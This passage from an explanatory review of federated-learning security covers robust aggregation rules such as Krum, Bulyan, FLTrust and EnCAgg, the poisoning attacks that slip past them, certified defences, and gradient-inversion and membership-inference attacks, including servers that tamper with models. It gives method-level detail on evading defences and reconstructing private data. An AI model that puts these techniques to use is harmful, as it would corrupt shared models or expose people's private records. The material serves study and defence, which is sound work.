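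To choose one client's model as the new shared model, the server has to compare every pair of clients, so 1,000 phones require 499,500 comparisons, each across all the parameters. This choice also discards the training that every other client did. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object on privacy grounds too, because others may partly reconstruct the chosen client's data from its model.

Krum needs n > 2f + 2, so a federation of ten can contain at most three Byzantine clients. Its guarantee also assumes IID data and requires honest clients to agree closely:

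η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

Here g is the true gradient, d is the number of parameters, and √d · σ is the typical distance between an honest client's gradient and g. The factor η depends on the number of clients and attackers. For ten clients and two attackers, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues gives η = 6, so the typical honest error must be less than a sixth of the length of g. The gradient shrinks as the model improves, but the differences between clients don't necessarily shrink with it, so Blanchard and colleagues prove only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small. Inside that region, attackers can exploit the noise.

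Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. In the example, keeping four gives 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, with a mean of 1.0. Practitioners generally prefer it because it discards fewer updates than Krum, but Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof only for a slower version that reruns Krum after removing each chosen update. They left open whether the guarantee also holds when the server scores the updates once and takes the m lowest. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that it does, as long as fewer than half the clients are Byzantine and m is at most n − f.

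Comparing updates by the distance between whole vectors can miss a large change to one parameter. *Cronus* (2019) describes an attack by El Mhamdi and colleagues in which the malicious client sends the honest average for every parameter except one, which it sets to a large value. If the honest values for each of d parameters have standard deviation σ, two honest updates are about σ√(2d) apart, but the honest average is only about σ√d from each of them. The attacker can therefore move its one parameter by up to roughly σ√d before its update is further from the honest updates than they are from each other. In a model with a million parameters, that is about 1,000 standard deviations.

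*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that a rule that returns one client's whole update can fail even when most of the values for every parameter are correct. Suppose five clients each send values for five parameters, and each client's value is wrong for a different parameter. Four of the five values for every parameter are correct, but each client's update contains one wrong value, so the rule returns a wrong value whichever client it picks.

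Bulyan, which El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed in reply to their own attack, adds a check on each parameter. The server runs Krum repeatedly, moving the winner to a shortlist each time, until the shortlist has n − 2f updates. For each parameter, it then averages the n − 4f shortlisted values closest to the median. With seven clients and one attacker, it shortlists five updates and averages three values per parameter. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) reports that this cuts an attacker's leeway to the order of 1/√d. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients, so fewer than a quarter can be Byzantine. Fang and colleagues also consider it unscalable because it runs Krum so many times.

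### The middle of each parameter

In 2018, Yin and colleagues analysed the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which treat each parameter separately. In the example, the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end and averages the remaining 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which gives 1.03. This is slightly above the honest mean because the server also dropped the honest 0.9.

Both rules tolerate Byzantine clients as long as they make up less than half of all clients. With the trimmed mean, the server must drop at least as many values at each end as there are Byzantine clients, so it needs an upper limit on their number. Sorting values takes less computation than measuring distances between all pairs of clients. Fang and colleagues note that both rules achieve the best possible error rate, up to a constant factor, when the training objective is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped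 with a single lowest point. Neural networks do not have such objectives, so this result does not apply to them.

If most clients are honest, the median is guaranteed to lie within the range of honest values, but it can still have the wrong sign. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives an example in which three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the server uses an honest client's value but moves the parameter in the opposite direction from the honest mean.

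The geometric median treats the update as a whole. It is the vector v that minimises

Σᵢ ‖v − Vᵢ‖

Because the distances are not squared, a very distant update has no more influence than a near one. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it again gives 1.0. It also tolerates attackers up to just under half of the clients. No formula gives it directly, so the server approximates it by repeatedly averaging the updates, giving less weight to those farther from the current estimate. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui point out that a server can compute these averages without seeing individual updates, though this takes several exchanges per round.

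### Length, direction and clean data

Model replacement depends on sending a very long update. Norm clipping limits length directly by shortening any update longer than C:

V_clipped = V · min(1, C / ‖V‖)

With C = 2, the five updates in the example become 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 2, and their mean is 1.2. Clipping requires no comparisons between clients and no estimate of how many are malicious. It also leaves the attackers in the average, where f of them can together contribute up to f · C / n in every round. Lowering C reduces their influence but also slows down honest clients that have a lot to contribute. (Private training uses the same operation, with noise, for a different purpose.)

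FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, is a defence against Sybils, the fake clients that one attacker controls. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds and reduces the weight of clients whose totals are too similar. It measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Because FoolsGold penalises similarity, whereas Krum favours it, it does not need an honest majority. But it assumes that honest clients have clearly different data, and it cannot detect an attacker who uses only one client. The server also has to store a history for every client, which is hard with millions of phones.

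In FLTrust (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a small clean dataset, typically around 100 examples, and uses it to compute its own update. The server weights each client's update by its cosine similarity to the server's update, or by zero if the similarity is negative. It then rescales every client's update to the length of the server's update and takes the weighted average. This can work even when most clients are malicious. The main requirement is that the clean data resemble the clients' data, which may be difficult for an operator who chose federated learning because it could not obtain such data.

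FLAME, which Nguyen and colleagues designed against backdoors in 2021, combines several of these ideas. The server clusters the updates by direction, keeps a cluster that contains more than half the clients, and discards the rest. It clips the remaining updates to the median length of all the updates, then adds random noise to the new model to weaken any surviving backdoor. FLAME assumes that most clients are honest. It must compare every pair of updates, as Krum does, and the noise can lower accuracy.

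The table applies these rules to the example and to a second set of updates in which no client is malicious. It omits Bulyan because Bulyan needs at least seven clients to tolerate one attacker, and FoolsGold because all five updates point the same way when there is only one parameter.

| Rule | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 10 (last client malicious) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 (all honest) | Clients needed to tolerate f attackers |
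|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.8 | 2 | Tolerates none |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1 | 2f + 3 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping four | 1.0 | 1 | 2f + 1 |
| Median or geometric median | 1.0 | 1 | 2f + 1 |
| Trimmed mean, one off each end | 1.03 | 1 | 2f + 1 |
| Norm clipping at length 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No threshold; damage grows with f |
| FLTrust, with a server update of 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | No threshold; needs clean data |
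| FLAME, before noise | 0.98 | 1 | 2f + 1 |

### When the outlier is honest

In the second example, the honest mean is 2, but most of the robust rules return 1. If the client that sent 6 is a hospital with unusual patients, the shared model learns nothing from it under those rules. Clipping keeps a little of the hospital's influence and returns 1.2, the same result as when the outlier was an attacker.

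Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that rules of this kind contradict the purpose of federated learning, because they assume IID data and discard the clients whose data differ. They found that alternative rules significantly degraded the shared model. Krum also made backdoors easier to plant, because an attacker who controlled a tiny share of the participants was highly likely to supply the model that Krum selected.

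A better rule cannot fully solve this problem. Suppose the server receives 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 and knows that one client may be malicious. If the client that sent 6 is malicious, the honest clients all sent 1, and the right answer is 1. If a client that sent 1 is malicious, the honest updates are 1, 1, 1 and 6, and the right answer is their average, 2.25. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it cannot tell which case it is in. A robust rule has to return 1, because any other answer would be wrong when the honest clients agree exactly. In the second case, that answer is off by 1.25.

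Bareilles and colleagues measure this kind of error with a coefficient κ*. For a given rule, it is the largest possible value of

(squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean) / (variance of the honest updates)

over all sets of updates and all choices of which n − f clients are honest. They show that κ* is at least f / (n − 2f) for every rule, in line with a similar bound in *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah and colleagues, 2023). The example reaches this limit exactly. The squared error is 1.25² = 1.5625, the variance of 1, 1, 1 and 6 is 4.6875, and their ratio is 1/3, which is also f / (n − 2f) for five clients and one attacker. The limit is 0.125 when a tenth of the clients are malicious and 2 when two fifths are. At half, no rule has a finite coefficient.

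Actual rules do worse than this minimum, which is 0.33 for ten clients and two attackers. Krum's coefficient is between 1 and 7.8 according to the formulas from Bareilles and colleagues, and Multi-Krum's is between 1.3 and 4.4 when it keeps eight updates. These ranges overlap, so the theory does not yet show that Multi-Krum is better in the worst case for a federation of this size, although it does better in experiments.

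Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in 2022 that the error persists through training. Let δ be the share of Byzantine clients and ζ² the mean squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. No algorithm can guarantee a final gradient whose squared length is below the order of δζ². More rounds and larger batches do not lower this bound, because ζ² reflects lasting differences in the clients' data. If all clients had the same data distribution, ζ² would be zero and this particular bound would disappear.

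### Why small coordinated shifts get through

Attackers can also hide malicious updates within the normal variation among honest ones. In *A Little Is Enough*, the malicious clients shift every parameter by z standard deviations from the honest mean. If there are d parameters, each with standard deviation σ, the squared distance between a malicious update and an honest one is about (1 + z²) · dσ², compared with about 2dσ² between two honest updates. When z is below 1, the malicious update is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to each other.

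The effect is stronger when several malicious clients send the same update, because the distance between identical updates is zero. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its 37 nearest neighbours. If z = 1, an honest client scores about 37 × 2 = 74, in units of dσ². A malicious client has 11 neighbours at distance zero and needs only 26 honest ones, so it scores about 52, and Krum selects its update because the score is lower. Baruch and colleagues point out that a single client could send the malicious update against Krum, since Krum uses only one update. They explain that when a model has very many parameters, even the best honest update has a few values far from the mean. An attacker can avoid such large errors and make small ones everywhere, all in a harmful direction.

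Xie, Koyejo and Gupta reach a similar result with a different attack. Their attackers send the honest average multiplied by a small negative number, −ε. This update is close to zero and therefore fairly close to the other clients' updates. Under conditions they state, which include a large enough number of honest clients, Krum selects it and the model moves in the opposite direction to the honest average. Krum's guarantee fails here because the honest clients' updates differ too much relative to the length of the gradient.

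One reply is to reduce the disagreement. With client momentum, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi analysed in 2021, each client sends a running average of its gradients:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ

If β is 0.9 and the noise in each round is independent, the standard deviation of the momentum mₜ is √(0.1/1.9), or about 0.23, times that of a single gradient. Attackers who want to stay within the honest spread can then deviate less than a quarter as far. But momentum averages out only the noise between rounds, not the lasting differences between gradients that come from clients' different datasets. It also does not help with a phone that takes part once in 10,000 rounds, because the phone has no recent gradients to average.

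Bucketing, from the 2022 paper by the same three researchers, randomly divides clients into small groups, averages the updates in each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averaging brings unusual honest updates closer to the rest, but one malicious client can corrupt its whole group's average. With ten clients in pairs, two attackers can corrupt two of the five averages, which the median tolerates. Three attackers can corrupt three, a majority, and so defeat the median, which would have tolerated three attackers without bucketing.

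Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, before the server applies another rule. This gives an error of the order of f / n, which matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant. It requires another comparison of all pairs of updates. The lone honest outlier in the earlier example still has no effect on the median. Its update of 6 becomes (6 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.25, but the others stay at 1, so the median is still 1.

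### Certified defences

All the guarantees so far concern the combined update or the progress of training. A certified defence instead guarantees that the model's answer to a particular input is the same as it would have been without the attack. That answer may still be wrong if the model would have got it wrong without the attack.

CRFL, the 2021 defence discussed earlier for its test against split triggers, clips the shared model's parameters and adds random noise to them in each round. To make a prediction, the operator creates many noisy copies of the model and takes a majority vote. If an attack has moved the parameters only slightly, the clean and poisoned models produce almost the same distribution of votes, so a prediction with a clear lead does not change.

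The certificate covers triggers up to a size limit, measured by how much the attacker changes each poisoned training input. The limit rises with the winner's margin and the amount of noise. It falls when there are more attackers, when they poison a larger share of their data, or when they scale their updates by a larger factor. The proof assumes a convex training objective, and the experiments used logistic regression, a single-layer model, so they do not certify a deep network.

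Another approach works whatever malicious clients send, provided there are few of them. Cao, Jia and Gong proposed in 2021 to train many separate models, each on a small random group of clients, and let the models vote. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious and each model uses ten clients. About 0.98¹⁰, or 82 per cent, of the models then have no malicious client. At worst, the other 18 per cent all switch from the leading answer to the runner-up, so an answer that leads by more than about 37 percentage points is safe. With 20 malicious clients out of 1,000, Cao and colleagues certified the correct answer for 88 per cent of MNIST test images. The operator has to train and run hundreds of models to get this guarantee, which would be expensive if the models were large.

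### Six rules in the Blades benchmark

*Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) reports about 1,500 trials of attacks that aim to reduce overall accuracy. The trials tested the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and three newer rules that combine several filters (DnC, ClippedClustering and SignGuard). The datasets were CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and motion data from 30 people carrying smartphones. The trials on the two image sets used 60 clients, up to 40 per cent of them malicious, and every client took part in every round.

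The newer rules generally did better, but the results depended heavily on how clients trained. Clients that reversed the sign of their gradients did little harm under FedSGD. Under FedAvg with 20 local steps per round, they disrupted four of the six rules on Fashion MNIST when they made up 15 per cent of clients, and DnC failed with only 5 per cent. In contrast, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* and the Min-Max attack had significant effects under FedSGD and much weaker ones under FedAvg. The original tests of DnC and SignGuard had used only FedSGD.

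SignGuard stopped both of these stealthy attacks by checking the proportion of positive and negative values in each update. Li, Ngai and colleagues then changed the attack to keep that proportion normal, and SignGuard no longer stopped it. They also tried bucketing, which did not perform as well as the other rules, though they give no figures. Uneven data made the attack from *A Little Is Enough* much more effective on CIFAR-10.

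The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under that attack, with and without momentum. Client momentum is the method described above, and server momentum averages the combined updates over time.

| Rule | 10% malicious, no momentum | 10%, client momentum | 20%, no momentum | 20%, server momentum | 20%, client momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 86.1 | 89.5 | 73.5 | 59.9 | 85.9 |
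| Median | 69.4 | 84.0 | 27.9 | 14.3 | 52.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.0 | 89.6 | 66.7 | 41.3 | 81.7 |
| DnC | 85.8 | 89.4 | 68.6 | 50.0 | 83.6 |
| ClippedClustering | 85.8 | 89.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 83.1 |

Client momentum raised accuracy under every rule, by about 10 to 24 points when 20 per cent of clients were malicious. Averaging after the server had combined the updates was too late to help, and lowered accuracy at that level. The plain mean, with no defence, had the highest accuracy in four of these five columns, and in eight of nine when the results for 15 per cent are included. These results don't justify using the plain mean, since one huge update would ruin it, but they do show that the defences gave no protection against an attack designed to evade them.

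Huge updates can also do damage indirectly. When 10 per cent of clients sent random noise on Fashion MNIST, four of the six rules failed, partly because the disturbed model made honest clients' gradients grow out of control. Training became stable again when the honest clients limited the size of their gradients or normalised the values passed between layers.

### A defence that starts from known honest clients

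Most of the rules above fail once attackers are in the majority. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that limit by assuming that the server already knows at least two honest clients. The server projects all the updates onto the two directions in which they vary most. It then measures the distances between the known honest clients' projected updates and uses one of the shorter distances as a radius for grouping nearby updates. It keeps the group that contains or lies nearest to the known honest clients' updates and discards any other groups.

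The server does not yet accept or reject isolated updates, because they may come from honest clients with unusual data. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group, and the server regroups the updates together with these points. An isolated update can join the honest group if the artificial points connect it to that group. The server then averages the original, full-length updates of the clients in the group.

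Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested EnCAgg on datasets including CIFAR-10, with 20 clients, and a news-recommendation dataset, with 50. Malicious clients could behave honestly in some rounds, so the percentages of malicious clients below are maximums. The attack again comes from *A Little Is Enough*, and the figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Rule | No attack | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
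|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 82.0 | 37.1 | 16.8 |
| Krum | 73.5 | 73.3 | 17.2 |
| Median | 62.1 | 31.9 | 16.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2 | 36.2 | 16.7 |
| FLTrust | 80.6 | 56.5 | 20.2 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.7 |

In the column without an attack, discarding honest updates lowers accuracy by about 9 points for Krum and 20 for the median. FLTrust did poorly against this attack, but it kept 79.4 per cent accuracy under another one with 60 per cent of clients malicious, so the lack of an honest majority alone does not explain its poor result here.

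These figures are hard to reconcile with Blades, where the plain mean still reached 86 per cent accuracy when 10 per cent of clients were malicious. The two groups used different networks and numbers of clients, and apparently somewhat different versions of the attack. Krum's good result with 10 per cent of clients malicious also conflicts with the collapse Baruch and colleagues reported, although they used more attackers. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies.

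EnCAgg's accuracy depended on choosing a small radius, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues do not describe how they divided the image data among clients, so it is unclear how well it works on strongly non-IID data. The filter checks only two directions, so an attacker can put harmful changes in the others. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested this attack with 60 per cent of clients malicious, EnCAgg still reached 94.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.7 to 76.1 per cent for the other rules. Their mathematical bound is less reassuring, because the distance it allows between an accepted update and an honest one grows with the number of parameters.

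The defence also relies on the strong assumption that the server knows some honest clients. A consortium of hospitals might vouch for some of its members, but a company training on anonymous phones would find that harder. A server that knows several honest clients could average only their updates, which would be safe against any number of attackers. The full defence is better only to the extent that the remaining honest clients improve on that result, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues do not report the comparison.

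## What can an update reveal about private data?

Most of the defences described above require the server to inspect each client's update. A server that sees individual updates can also try to work out what data produced them. The most ambitious attack of this kind, gradient inversion, reconstructs the training examples themselves. Other attacks establish only whether a particular record was in the data, or whether the data had some general property.

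### Recovering an input by division

Some layers of a neural network give their input away exactly. In a fully connected layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant, called the bias:

zᵢ = Wᵢ · x + bᵢ

Let eᵢ be the slope of the model's loss with respect to output i, or that output's error for short. By the chain rule,

gradient for the weights Wᵢ = eᵢ · x

gradient for the bias bᵢ = eᵢ

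The server receives both the weight gradient and the bias gradient, so it can divide the first by the second to obtain the input x. If the weight gradient is (1.0, −0.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5, the input was (2, −1). This works for any output with a non-zero error, and the server does not have to guess anything about the data.

*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that this division recovers the input to a fully connected layer anywhere in a network. If every layer is fully connected, the server can recover the original data. Image classifiers usually start with convolutional layers and have a fully connected layer only at the end, so division recovers the features that the earlier layers extracted, not the image itself.

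The last layer's gradients also reveal the label. When a classifier trains on one example with the standard cross-entropy loss, the bias gradient for each class is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct, so only the correct class has a negative gradient. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) showed in *iDLG* that the label can always be recovered from the gradients in this setting.

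A batch of several examples blurs the result, because the client sends the average of their gradients. Suppose a second record, (4, 3), has an error of 0.3 at the same output. The weight gradients add up to 0.5 × (2, −1) + 0.3 × (4, 3) = (2.2, 0.4), and the bias gradients to 0.8. Division now gives (2.75, 0.5), a weighted mixture that matches neither record. (Averaging halves both sums, which does not change the ratio.)

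An attacker can sometimes still separate the records in the mixture. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero and passes back no gradient when a neuron's sum is negative. If only one record in the batch activates a neuron, the attacker can recover that record exactly from the neuron's gradients. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that later attacks exploit such regularities to separate batches of up to 200 records, even when the server is honest but curious. These attacks require the batch to have fewer records than the input has features.

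### Searching for data that fit the gradient

For convolutional networks, most attackers search for the data instead. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, described the basic method. The server starts with an image and a label made of random numbers, feeds them through the current model, and computes the gradient they would produce. It measures how far this is from the gradient g that the client sent, adjusts the image and label to reduce the distance, and repeats. It is looking for the x′ and y′ that minimise

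‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖²

where ∇L(x′, y′) is the gradient of the loss for the guessed data. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to fit the data. Here the weights stay fixed and the data change.

On small pictures of digits, objects and faces, the reconstructions were almost identical to the originals. The method also recovered most of the wording of three sentences from a language model's gradients. But the conditions favoured the attacker. Zhu and colleagues used networks with random, untrained weights, replaced ReLU with a smoother function called the sigmoid, and removed the strides, which make a network skip pixels. Batches took longer to reconstruct, and the largest contained eight images.

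Geiping and colleagues changed how the attack measures a match. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction carries information about the image. Their attack minimises

1 − cos(∇L(x′, y), g) + α · TV(x′)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. Total variation (TV) sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so this term penalises noisy images, and α sets its weight. The attack assumes the label y is known, since the server can usually recover it separately.

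They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A PSNR of 20 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel error of a tenth of the full brightness range, and 40 decibels to a hundredth. On the untrained network from *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, the older method scored 46 decibels and the new one 18. On a trained ResNet, a more realistic design, the older method failed, scoring only 7 decibels, while the new one averaged 14 and produced recognisable pictures.

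The new attack even worked on full-size photographs and a trained 152-layer network, though unevenly. It recovered pictures of fish well but barely recovered a black swan. When it was given the averaged gradient of 100 small images, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few clearly showed the object. Geiping and colleagues also found that 100 local training steps on a single image did not prevent reconstruction. That test used an untrained network and only one image, so it is weak evidence about a client that trains on varied data.

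### Filling the gaps with a generator

Many different images can produce nearly the same gradient, so an attacker needs another way to choose among them. In *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021) used a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic images of a certain kind. The attacking server searches only among images this model can produce. They also found that a server without a suitable model could train one from the gradients it received over many rounds.

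In *Learning to Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a model on auxiliary data to turn gradients directly into training examples, rather than searching for the examples. On both image and language tasks, their attack broke defences, including gradient compression, that had worked well against earlier attacks.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested all three families of attack: optimisation attacks, which search over the data directly; generation attacks, which use a generative model; and analytic attacks, which calculate the data in closed form. They found that a realistic picture can be misleading evidence that the gradient leaked private data. One attack used a generator pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced the client's gradient with random noise, the attack still produced a plausible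 picture of the right kind of object, as long as it was given the label. This showed that the gradient had contributed little beyond what the label and the generator supplied.

Another generator-based attack could recover actual pixels, but only from models with sigmoid activations, which current models rarely use. The method in *Learning to Invert* needs auxiliary data that resemble the clients' data, and Guo and colleagues doubt that a server would have any. Their doubt is more convincing for private messages than for chest X-rays, which are available in large public collections.

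### Servers that tamper with the model

A malicious server can change the model so that updates reveal more about the private data. According to Geiping and colleagues, reconstruction is then nearly trivial, because the server can put a fully connected layer at the start of the network and recover the inputs by division. The server still has to separate the examples in a batch.

Robbing the Fed, an attack that Fowl and colleagues published in 2022, separates the examples in a batch by sorting them into bins. The server adds a layer whose neurons all measure the same quantity, such as an image's brightness, but each neuron responds only above its own cutoff. Suppose a batch contains images with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and two neurons have cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.7. The first neuron responds to the second and third images, and the other neuron responds only to the third. If the server has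 arranged for the third image to contribute equally to both neurons' gradients, subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's leaves only the second image's contribution. Dividing the weight gradient that remains by the bias gradient that remains then recovers the second image exactly.

With 1,000 bins and batches of 64, Guo and colleagues recovered 60 of 64 images from CIFAR-10 and 61 of 64 from ImageNet. The added layer makes the model larger, and more bins mean more parameters to send.

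Other attacks keep the architecture and alter only the parameters. In Fishing (Wen and colleagues, 2022), the server makes the model less confident about one class, so that an example of that class produces a much larger gradient than the rest of the batch. The server then searches for an input that would produce this nearly isolated gradient. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, larger batches gave no protection. Some attacks of this type send different parameters to different clients, so that even the sum of the clients' updates exposes one client's update.

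Guo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because clients can detect the changes, but Geiping and colleagues point out that the user, or a provider the user trusts, would need to vet every incoming model. They also describe a hard-to-spot change in which the server swaps two rows of the final layer so that the model confuses two labels. This enlarges the gradients of a trained model and makes images easier to recover. A hospital could employ someone to look for such changes, but a phone user depends on software that may come from the company running the server.

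### Inferring membership and properties

An attacker may not need to recover the data to learn something private. Membership inference is working out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model trains only on patients with a certain disease, finding that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, showed that one client can infer membership in other clients' data, for example by detecting specific locations in it. Text models are particularly exposed because an update can reveal which words the client's text contained.

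Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr described a more active method in 2019. The attacker changes the parameters to increase the model's loss on the record in question, then watches how far that loss falls during further training. It tends to fall sharply if a client has the record, because that client trains on it, and less if no client does.

Property inference reveals properties of the training data that the model was not meant to learn. The attacker needs its own data, some with the property and some without. It computes updates from both, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and applies the classifier to the updates it observes. Melis and colleagues could tell when a particular person first appeared in the photos that clients were using to train a gender classifier.

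*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) repeated their attack on single batches. For at least one sensitive attribute, the gradients helped an attacker guess the attribute more than the model's learned features helped with the intended task. Seeing the features directly helped the attacker even more.

In their survey, Lyu and colleagues classify membership and property inference as attacks that need several rounds and some outside knowledge, while a server can reconstruct inputs from one round without such knowledge. However, answering a yes-or-no question takes much less information than reconstructing an image, so membership and property inference may still succeed where reconstruction fails.

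### How reconstruction fares under ordinary training

There were early doubts about whether reconstruction was practical. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) reported that the attacks published by then worked only with batches of up to 100 examples. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues found them impractical when clients update the statistics for batch normalisation during training. Batch normalisation rescales values inside the network by their mean and variance in the current batch. The researchers then designed an attack that works in this case too.

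Guo and colleagues ran the attack from *Inverting Gradients* on 64 images from each of several datasets, with 24,000 search steps per run. Reconstructions were worse for larger batches, higher resolutions, deeper networks and trained models. A single image was harder to recover from ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from the smaller ResNet-18. Repeated labels also made the attack harder, because images of the same class produce similar gradients. For a batch of four CIFAR-10 images, PSNR fell from 22.0 decibels when all the labels differed to 14.0 when all were the same.

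Under FedAvg, the server can try to reconstruct a client's images by simulating the client's local steps. Even when the server knew the learning rate, batch size and number of passes, the reconstructions had a PSNR of only 11.5 to 15.2 decibels, which is a typical pixel error of roughly a sixth to a quarter of the brightness range. Guo and colleagues conclude that ordinary FedAvg offers some resistance to optimisation attacks.

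Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, instead gave an honest-but-curious server almost every advantage. The server knows the label and receives the gradient of a single step, in most tests computed from one image that the researchers had picked because it seemed vulnerable. They also strengthened the attack on networks with batch normalisation. By default, a client updates its record of each mean as follows:

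new mean = 0.9 × old mean + 0.1 × batch mean

The server sends the old mean and gets the new one back, so it can calculate the batch mean. If the mean moves from 0.50 to 0.53, the batch mean was 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. Earlier attacks searched for images that matched the blended value of 0.53. The new attack uses 0.80, the value the client's own images produced.

The table summarises the results. COCO is a dataset of everyday scenes with labelled objects. YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR are object detectors, and the other models are image classifiers. "Fixed statistics" means that the client normalises with stored values instead of values computed from the current batch. Developers usually fine-tune RetinaNet and DETR with fixed statistics, but not ResNet-18 or YOLOv8-nano.

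| Model | Data | Could the server recover recognisable content? |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normalising before each convolution | CIFAR-10 | Yes |
| ResNet-18, normalising after each convolution | CIFAR-10 | Only with fixed statistics |
| Swin-T and SwinV2-T, first layers adapted to small images | CIFAR-10 | Yes |
| ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, adapted in the same way | CIFAR-10 | No |
| Swin-T, standard design | ImageNet | Partly from one image; no from two |
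| SwinV2-T, ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, standard designs | ImageNet | No |
| YOLOv8-nano | COCO | Only faintly, and only with fixed statistics |
| RetinaNet and DETR | COCO | No |

Valadi and colleagues conclude that for modern, performance-optimised image models, an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images by optimisation, even at batch size one. They suspect that normalisation is a large part of the reason. When a network rescales its values using the current image, the gradient depends on that image in a more complicated way, which makes the image harder to recover. But normalisation does not explain everything, since RetinaNet was hard to attack even with fixed normalisation statistics.

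A failed attack could also mean that the search got stuck. To check this, the researchers moved step by step from random noise to the true image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same length. When each detector trained in its usual way, the best random step improved the match more than the step towards the true image 97 per cent of the time for YOLOv8-nano, 91 per cent for DETR and 68 per cent for RetinaNet. A search that starts from noise therefore has little to guide it. The test did not work at ImageNet resolution, where the step towards the true image always improved the match more, even for models that resisted the attack, so the only evidence for those models is that the attack failed.

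The study has other weaknesses. It used one target per setting, and chose the ImageNet image by testing on Swin-T. The researchers judged success partly by eye, because the usual similarity score was a poor guide. A ResNet-18 reconstruction they counted as a success scored 0.054, while a SwinV2-T reconstruction they counted as a failure scored 0.338. Several of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a company that develops federated-learning software and so has an interest in the results.

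The study's conclusion does not cover malicious servers, data other than images, or attackers with learned priors. GradViT (2022), for example, used a separate pretrained network to recover full-size images from vision transformers, and reported that transformers were more vulnerable than convolutional networks. Valadi and colleagues warn that medical imaging often uses small networks at low resolution, which resemble the set-ups they found vulnerable.

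### Exact recovery of tabular records

The attack by Diana and colleagues falls within two of these exclusions, because it uses a malicious server and mainly targets tables of numbers, such as income records. It also gives the attacker a way to verify the results. Tabular data can seem safer than images because an attacker cannot tell by eye whether a reconstructed row is correct.

The server keeps the agreed architecture but gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights and a different bias. As in Robbing the Fed, each neuron then has its own cutoff, and the differences between neighbouring neurons divide the batch into slices. The server discards empty slices and divides the rest further in later rounds.

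The server tests whether a slice contains a single record by resampling the last layer's weights between rounds. If it does, the gradient difference is always a multiple of that record and stays on the same line, whereas with two or more records their proportions change, and so does the direction. After isolating a record, the server recovers the features by division and finds the target value, such as the person's income, with a short search.

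In the main test, a client trained a three-layer fully connected network on 2,048 income records and sent one gradient for the whole batch. The server recovered all 2,048 records within 11 rounds and verified them by round 12, with no false reconstructions. An earlier attack of the same type needed 20 rounds, even when given a setting that an attacker could not normally know.

The result is compatible with the findings on images, but it shows that a large batch does not protect against a server that tampers with the parameters. The attack assumes that clients accept whatever parameters they receive. It also exploits the fully connected layers common in models for tabular data, and Diana and colleagues leave more complex architectures to future work.

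### A hospital pilot in Sweden

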